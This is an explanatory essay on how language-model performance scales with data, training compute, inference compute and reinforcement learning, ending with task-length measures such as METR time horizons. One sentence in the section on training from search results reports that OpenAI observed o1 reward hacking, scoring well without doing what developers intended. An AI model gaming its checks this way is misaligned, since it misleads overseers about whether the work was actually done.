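Some things are easy to learn from data. A program can estimate how often "the" follows "of" just by counting. The extra loss from a limited sample is then proportional to 1/D, where D is the amount of text, so doubling the text halves the extra loss. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) shows that neural networks also have this exponent of 1 when the model's size is fixed and data becomes plentiful.

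Language models that grow along with their data have much smaller exponents. One explanation is that they must fill in the gaps between examples in a space with many dimensions. If the examples lie along a line, halving the gaps takes twice as many examples. On a surface it takes four times as many, and in d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many, which is about a million times as many when d is 20. Here d is the number of independent ways the data vary, which can be much smaller than the number of values in each example.

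The loss can fall faster than the gaps shrink. If a model draws straight lines between nearby examples, its error grows as the square of the gap, so its squared error grows as the fourth power. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) therefore predicts an exponent of about 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this with networks trained to imitate randomly generated networks, where they could control the dimension d. But Bahri and colleagues found a less clear relation on standard image datasets.

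The theory is hard to test on language because the exponent depends on the floor. OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 for model size implies about 53 dimensions, while Hoffmann's 0.34 implies about 12. Barkeshli and colleagues also doubt that the theory applies to text at all, because a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious smooth space with gaps to fill.

Another explanation is that models have to learn increasingly rare skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and that it learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If the kth most common piece is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.1, then after the model has learned the first n pieces, the total frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.1. Halving the loss therefore takes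 2^10, or about 1,000, times as many pieces. The new pieces are also rarer, so the model needs about 2,000 times as much text for each to appear often enough to be learned. That gives an exponent for data of about 0.09, close to the 0.095 that OpenAI measured.

Michaud and colleagues tested this by sorting a language model's predictions into skills, grouping those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law their theory requires. Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in board-game positions.

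*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes instead that a model learns skills in sequence, with each one starting to improve when the model has finished learning the one before. Training time then grows in proportion to the number of skills, however rare they are. Both accounts have a problem if the frequency of the kth most common skill is exactly proportional to 1/k, as is roughly true of words, because they then predict no improvement from larger models.

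Barkeshli and colleagues also showed that loss can follow a power law without rare skills. They trained small models to predict random walks through a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, data with no power laws in it. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data. The exponent for size fell from about 1.0 to 0.5 when they moved from simple sequences, in which each token depends only on the last, to text generated by small language models. The complexity of language may therefore explain why the returns are poor, even if it doesn't explain the power law itself.

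*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations for scaling laws, and the explanations often predict different exponents. None has become generally accepted since.

Models trained on other kinds of data can have different exponents from language models. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to models of individual biological cells and found exponents of 0.81 for size and 0.57 for data. At those values, halving the reducible loss takes only eight times the compute. The chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) have exponents of about 1 for size and 0.54 for data. Machine learning can therefore have much better returns in other domains than in language, at least over the ranges in these experiments.

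### Choosing what a model reads

Scaling experiments usually take their text from a fixed mixture, so most of each new batch repeats what the model already knows. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed that a good method of selecting examples can, in theory, make error fall exponentially with the number of training examples, instead of as a power law, by keeping the amount of new information per example from shrinking. In tests on image recognition, selection did make error fall faster than a power law.

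Keeping the hardest training examples worked best when there was plenty of data, but when there was little, the model learned more from easy ones. The method also needs a reliable way to rank examples before training on them, which is difficult for the varied text used to train language models.

Selecting training examples reduces the computation needed to improve a language model more than it reduces the data needed. As the model improves, fewer of the available examples contain anything it hasn't learned, so the developer must search an increasingly large pool to find useful ones. A developer who has already used most of the world's good text can't avoid this need for more data by selecting more carefully.

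### How much text there is

Under the 2020 rule, a hundredfold increase in compute required only 3.5 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's rule, it requires about ten times as much, which made the supply of text a serious limit. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's team estimated that a model of that size should be trained on 4.3 trillion. The table shows some of their other estimates.

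| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| 67 billion | 1.7 trillion | 6.9 × 10^23 |
| 1 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 10 trillion | 292 trillion | 1.75 × 10^28 |

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The table gives a rough check on that forecast. A model that needs 292 trillion tokens also needs nearly 900 times GPT-4's compute. If training compute quadruples every year, it would reach that level about five years after GPT-4's 2023 release, so the shortage would arrive in about 2028.

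Developers could reach the limit sooner if they train small models on more data than Hoffmann's rule recommends, which they may do because small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, over 90 times the rule's 20 tokens per parameter. Developers could reach the limit later by training larger models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss, so a company with plenty of chips but too little text can make up for the missing text, up to a point, by training a larger model.

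The forecast period has now begun, but the leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how much text they have left. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of Epoch's estimate, but earlier Qwen models had generated some of that text.

Training a model on the same text more than once helps, up to a point. Chinchilla's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but only 13 percent of its collection of computer code. In experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, up to four passes through a text were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but further passes helped less and less until they added nothing. Under Hoffmann's rule, the text needed grows as the square root of compute, so four useful passes allow 16 times the compute that one pass would. If compute quadruples every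 year, repeating text would delay a shortage of new text by two years.

Developers can also use models to write new training text. In 2023 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 7 billion tokens of carefully filtered code and synthetic textbooks. It solved about half of a standard set of Python exercises, more than some models ten times its size that were trained on over a hundred times as much text. But GPT-3.5, which had been trained on far more human text, wrote the textbooks. Phi-1 therefore shows that a small model can learn quickly from good text written by another model, but not that a model can learn something new from text it writes itself.

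Quality declines if each generation of models learns only from the output of the previous one. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that such models first lose the rare parts of the original data. If Michaud's theory is right, those are the parts that further scaling would teach. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoid this decline if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it.

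Synthetic data can add new information when something other than the model checks it. A computer can run a program or verify a proof, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect that developers may get past a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by letting AI systems learn from their own interactions in simulations and the real world. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, but much less certain for subjects such as history or management, where nobody has a quick way to check a new answer.

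A shortage of text might matter less than it sounds, according to Hoffmann's formula. After a model had read 300 trillion tokens once, the loss due to limited text would be 0.01 to 0.03, depending on which estimates of the formula's constants are right, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for Chinchilla. But this calculation extends the formula to 600 times more text than the largest amount in the original experiments. The formula also describes only the average loss, and abilities that people care about a great deal can account for a tiny part of that average.

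### What a lower loss is worth

Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the end of a stock phrase. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and a better model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 1 percent to 90 percent. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1. Averaged over all tokens, the loss falls by only 0.0045, about a fifth of a percent for a model like Chinchilla, even though the model now gets nearly all of these calculations right instead of almost none.

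Real language models seem to improve suddenly on some types of example even while their average loss falls smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work from the same year that split the loss by type of example and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. The theory of rare skills predicts this too, since each skill may appear suddenly while the average loss over thousands of them declines smoothly.

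A small reduction in a language model's loss can accompany a much larger improvement on an exam, as a comparison of Chinchilla and Gopher shows. By both the original formula and its corrected version, Chinchilla's loss should be only 1 to 3 percent below Gopher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, over seven points more than Gopher, so its share of wrong answers was nearly a fifth lower.

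The same formulas predict that going from GPT-3 to a well-proportioned model with GPT-4's compute would reduce the loss by 5 to 8 percent, and users noticed a huge difference. A further tenfold increase in compute would reduce it by only about 2 percent. This may help to explain the reception of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it had used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and that, according to press reports, the results had disappointed OpenAI. He thought that progress no longer followed the earlier scaling curve, although he acknowledged that others disagreed, and his interviewer suggested that good text may have been running out. Neither explanation is needed to account for a small improvement, because the earlier curve already predicted one.

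Loss is still a useful guide to ability when developers train models in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues found that models with a lower loss on the kind of text they were trained on also had a lower loss on books and Wikipedia, with a roughly constant gap between the two. Loss stops being a good guide when developers change how they train models after pretraining. OpenAI's o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the ECI at almost the same loss, because OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering.

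## Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and reinforcement learning

A trained language model gives better answers if it does more work on each question. OpenAI's o1, for example, writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Every token takes inference compute, so a chain 30 times as long takes roughly 30 times as much. A user can also have a model attempt the same question many times and keep the best attempt, or have many copies of it work together. Unlike training, this extra work costs money every time the model is used.

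### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has two graphs of o1's score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. One plots the score against the compute OpenAI used to teach o1 to reason, and the other against the compute o1 used to answer. Both graphs have a logarithmic compute axis, and the points lie near a straight line, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor.

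OpenAI left the numbers off that axis, but Ord worked out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that it covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase and nine per doubling. If a score of 20 percent cost $1 a question, 50 percent would cost $10 and 80 percent would cost $100.

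The rise from 20 to 80 percent is equivalent to 482 points on the Elo scale, because the odds of a right answer change from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. That is 241 points per tenfold increase in compute, almost exactly the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found for chess programs. The match may be a coincidence, because an exam score averages over many problems and an Elo rating comes from games. Still, longer reasoning in a language model and deeper search in a chess program seem to bring returns of about the same size.

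A better model can shift the line to the left, make it steeper or raise the level at which it flattens. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord considers a shift to the left the least impressive, because it only divides an exponentially rising cost by a constant. He also warns against comparing models at different points on the axis. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, where o1 had scored at most 32 percent. But o3 used about $3,000 of compute per puzzle, whereas an untrained person would have solved one for $3.

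### What repeated attempts can do

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1 percent, 69 attempts give an even chance of success and 459 give a 99 percent chance. The last column of the table shows the average over a test with five equal-sized groups of problems, with p equal to 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percent.

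| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.01% | Average over the five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 75% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 93% |

The chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average score improves much more slowly, because further attempts add nothing on problems the model has already solved, and the unsolved ones have the lowest p. In this example, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly one more group of problems, which adds about 20 points. The average therefore rises in a nearly straight line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

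Real tests give similar results. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem, and Ord points out that their results also look like a straight line between about 20 and 80 percent. So the straight line on OpenAI's graph can't show that o1 does better than a weaker model making many attempts, though Ord guessed that o1 does.

The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs to know which one. A computer can check a Lean proof or run a program. Where no such check exists, a common substitute is taking the most frequent answer, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong. On the AIME, o1 scored 74 percent with one attempt, 83 percent with a vote among 64, and 93 percent when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, voting raised o1's score only from 77.3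 to 78.0 percent.

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, which a selection program picked from many candidates. With randomly picked submissions, it would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because the contest's judging system checked the candidates in place of the selection program.

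An unreliable checker limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose one attempt in 100 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one in every 100 wrong answers. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right only about half the time, however many attempts are made.

### Curves for the models of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on multi-step attacks against simulated computer networks. Performance rose with the logarithm of inference compute. Increasing the tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved it by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. But using newer models improved performance more, with no extra tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

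On another set of cyber tasks, AISI found that older models gained little from the largest budgets while newer ones kept improving. This is real progress by Ord's standard, because the curves have become steeper or flatten out later. In a METR test that Ord cited in early 2025, people gained much more from extra time than any model did. AISI concludes that tests with a fixed budget can underestimate what the newest models can do.

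Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more tokens because it is doing a larger task, which would also take a person longer. Higher token use therefore isn't always a sign of poor returns. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests on seven benchmarks, models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer.

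ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, notes in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases. The software around the model can matter more than reasoning time. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent for $26,098 on the standard setup, at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's own setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With it, the model scored 99.9 percent for $18,817, and still scored 96.7 percent with the reasoning setting at "none". Extrapolating from scores and costs on the standard setup would therefore have greatly overestimated the cost of a near-perfect score.

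ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than people to carry out a solution, so it did not win by trying moves at random.

### Ord's accounts of where the gains come from

Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to teach models to reason. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to work out how much of the gain came from reasoning better and how much from reasoning longer.

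Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had trained to reason, with Sonnet 3.6, which he assumed was the starting point for that training. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. At the length of Sonnet 3.6's answers, the line is slightly above Sonnet 3.6's score. Ord attributes that gap to better reasoning and the further rise along the line to longer reasoning.

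| Benchmark | Better reasoning | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed about half the gain to better reasoning and about half to longer reasoning. They measured the effect of better reasoning by turning off Sonnet 3.7's hidden reasoning, but its visible answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, so part of the half they attributed to better reasoning also came from length.

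Ord's split understates how much RL contributed to the gains. Ord acknowledges that training is what allowed Sonnet 3.7 to use reasoning chains up to 30 times as long, yet his method attributes the whole benefit to longer reasoning. The percentages are more useful as a guide to cost, since they show how much of the gain users must pay for each time they use the model.

In his essay on how RL scales, Ord found that o1's score rose half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take a 10,000-fold increase. That rate is about 120 Elo points per tenfold increase. A later OpenAI graph covering both o1 and o3 shows a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

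One likely reason is that RL provides little information. In pretraining a model learns from every token, but an RL attempt can run for thousands of tokens and end in a single pass or fail. Ord estimates in *The Scaling Series* that this cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1 percent of the time. But these figures don't measure how useful the information is. Much of what a model learns from ordinary text is about wording, while every pass or fail is about whether it solved the problem.

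While developers did little RL, scaling it up added little to total training compute. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the total.

| RL compute before and after, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 times |

In July 2025 xAI published a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining when training Grok 4. In November Ord thought that the other leading companies were not far behind, and that after one or two more tenfold increases in RL compute, scaling up RL would no longer be cheap.

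He also estimated that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times the pretraining compute. He assumed that increasing training compute 100-fold improves performance as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold, and that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement. But Jones's experiments with Hex, one of the two sources for the 1,000-fold figure, imply about 225-fold. Using that figure would reduce the required growth in RL compute to about 50,000-fold, which is still unaffordable once RL makes up half of all training compute.

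### Experiments with reinforcement learning compute

Ord had to work from company graphs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran their own experiments, which took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its success on 1,000 others. It followed an S-shaped curve:

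share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the best recipe, which means the model has made 80 percent of its gain at twice M and 94 percent at four times M, so further compute soon adds almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run correctly predicted the second half, with a ceiling of about 65 percent. A power law fitted to the same points gave a ceiling of 100 percent, which was clearly wrong.

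For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, returns to RL eventually become worse than logarithmic, but developers can raise the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Longer chains of reasoning and larger training batches also raised it, and a much larger model overtook the small one with a sixth as much RL compute. Ord's line through o1 and o3 may reflect such improvements as well as added compute. If so, compute alone did even less than he estimated, but a forecast based only on compute would miss much of the likely progress.

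Pretraining also affects the returns to RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human chess games and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the success rate, and this amount was larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining. As total compute grew, the best share to use for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent for the smallest model in the comparison. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text also improved faster under RL after longer pretraining. If this holds for the largest models, Ord's separate estimates for pretraining and RL are too pessimistic, because more compute for one improves the returns to the other.

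RL has steeper returns in some games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games and gave them Elo ratings based on which of two agents scored higher on the same level. With each tenfold increase in training compute, ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, about twice the figure for o1. The game scores themselves were much harder to predict, because rewards often come in jumps. In Craftax, the best network size didn't rise steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

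### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of inference compute on a single question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a suitable smooth force acts on it. This settles one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

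The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, all running on an unreleased model. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports a similar figure from the company's executives.

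If the cost was between $3 million and $5 million, each million tokens cost $23 to $38. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they ran for a total of 880,000 hours, at $3 to $6 an hour. One person working full-time would take about 440 years to work that many hours, though an hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's work. The proof cost more than the prize, but far less than 90 years of research on the question must have cost.

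The price will probably fall. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a $4 million run would cost about $4,000 in five years and $4 in ten.

The run is weaker evidence about how much more a model can solve with more computation, because nobody has published a repeat with 100 or 1,000 agents. In the same effort, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. That took less than one percent of the agent-hours used on Navier–Stokes, but it was a different problem, and OpenAI then gave the Euler proof to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had also tried all the other open Millennium problems and announced no solutions to them at the time, but it had moved agents off those problems once Navier–Stokes looked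 promising.

Teams of agents can do far better than the formula for independent attempts suggests, because they can share partial results. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and an agent has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. An agent that has to find all ten steps at once succeeds about once in 10 billion attempts. If agents can check each step and pass it on, they need about ten attempts per step, or 100 in all. OpenAI did something similar when it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to others.

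Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof also relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had produced such breakdowns by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but the force they needed wasn't smooth enough to meet the prize conditions. The run therefore shows what heavy spending can add to a strong model and years of human research.

### Paying for the search once

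Once somebody has found a proof, everyone else can read it without repeating the search. Developers can also train a model on the results of searches that took a lot of computation, so that it finds similar answers directly. They let a model reason at length or make many attempts, keep the attempts that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them. AlphaZero's network learned in a similar way from the moves its search had chosen.

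Suppose each attempt costs one cent and the model needs 1,000 attempts per problem. Solving 100,000 training problems then costs $1 million. If the next model solves such problems on the first attempt, it saves $9.99 per problem, and the savings cover the $1 million after about 100,000 problems.

Repeating this cycle could in principle avoid logarithmic returns. Suppose a model improves by one step when it uses 100 times the inference compute, and training lets the next model do as well without the extra compute. The next search then starts from that higher level. After three rounds, a model would match what the original could do with a million times the inference compute, but no search would have used more than 100 times the usual amount. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification, and Ord regards it as a possible form of self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues think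 it plausible that reasoning models already produce better training data for their successors.

The cycle works only on problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. The RL method that Khatri and colleagues used compares each attempt's score with the average score of 16 attempts at the same problem. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from them. That happens 85 percent of the time for a problem the model solves once in 100 attempts, and 99.8 percent of the time for one it solves once in 10,000. As the model improves, developers have to keep finding new problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

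Training on a model's own attempts may also add little to what the model could already do with repeated sampling. In the larger chess models of Shen and colleagues, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat. For example, if a model solves a puzzle 20 percent of the time, 16 attempts give it a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Training that raises its single-attempt rate to 80 percent saves a lot of inference compute but adds less than three points to that chance. RL did more on some hard puzzles, where it led the models to correct moves they had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

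A result found by search helps the next model more when its methods apply to many other problems. A model that has memorised the Navier–Stokes proof can repeat it with very little computation, but may not be able to prove another theorem.

Training on search results also makes the quality of the checker more important. OpenAI observed cases of o1 reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers intended. If a checker accepts some wrong answers, a longer search finds more of them, and training then teaches the next model to produce them.

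## How small gains in accuracy change what a system can do

Much of the work that people pay for takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin all of it. A program with one wrong line may not run, and one wrong figure in a tax return makes the total wrong. In such work, a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a test of separate questions can determine whether a system is useful.

### From single steps to long tasks

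Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p. It then gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. If H is the number of steps it can complete with probability s, then p^H = s, and taking logarithms gives

H = ln s / ln p.

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5. At 99 percent accuracy per step, H is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, H is about 693 steps.

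| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | With an 80% chance | With a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate per step almost exactly doubles the length of task a system can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore give a false impression of slowing progress. For the length to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy per step has to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 points, and the last requires 2.

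The formula shows that small gains in accuracy can be valuable, but they may still take a lot of compute. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, task length rises as the same power. So if halving the error rate takes 50 times the compute, doubling the task length does too. That figure is about the lower of the two Chinchilla estimates for halving the reducible loss. Task length grows at least in proportion to compute only if each doubling of compute at least halves the error rate.

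The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed because their errors accumulate. But if a model gets 1 percent of steps wrong and then notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 0.1 percent of steps do lasting damage. It then has an even chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69.

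### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

The models had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted for many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. The benefit of size didn't seem to diminish, but Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes from each model family, too few to fit a scaling law.

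Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect for 100 turns if the record had no mistakes, but they too became less accurate when it did. A likely reason is that models are trained to continue a text in the most probable way, and a list of wrong answers is most likely to be followed by another wrong answer. When accuracy falls in this way, the formula overestimates how long a task a model can finish if p is based on its accuracy over the first few steps.

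Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also handle far more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, the large model DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could add over 100. With at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps and GPT-5 completed 2,176. By the formula, those lengths correspond to accuracies of about 99.95 and 99.99 percent per step, so an increase of 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 complete about five times as many steps.

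A few lines of ordinary code could do this task perfectly, and real work also involves choosing what to do next. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But they found that earlier errors made later ones more likely in more realistic tests too, including one in which models shop on a simulated website.

### Task length in human working time

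Real tasks don't come in equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long skilled people take. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes the original procedure. METR paid people extra for speed or success, gave them up to eight hours, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It gave the models the same tasks with no time limit. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits an S-shaped curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

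By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, growing a little over threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, estimates a doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

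A model with a 27-hour horizon can't be relied on for 27-hour tasks, since it fails half of them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to an earlier version of the graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* because 50 percent success is a low bar and the main problem with these systems is reliability. If failures occur at a constant rate, as in the step formula, the same model has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of just under nine hours and a 99 percent chance of completing one of 23 minutes.

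METR publishes time horizons for 80 percent success but not for 99 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the trend to be similar at higher reliability, because the 50 and 80 percent trends are similar to each other. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's curve has only two parameters and the 80 percent figure is therefore not fully independent of the 50 percent one, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

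The tasks are tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, none involve cooperating or competing with others, and few penalize mistakes. METR found that models did substantially worse when people graded their work as a whole. *How to game the METR plot* adds that an earlier version of the task set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were also kinds that developers were training their models to do.

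The trend is better supported than any single model's horizon. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a separate set of machine-learning tasks and finds that horizons double about every five months. But its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, three times METR's.

METR's November update added longer, more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

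### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides figures from real work. The company estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

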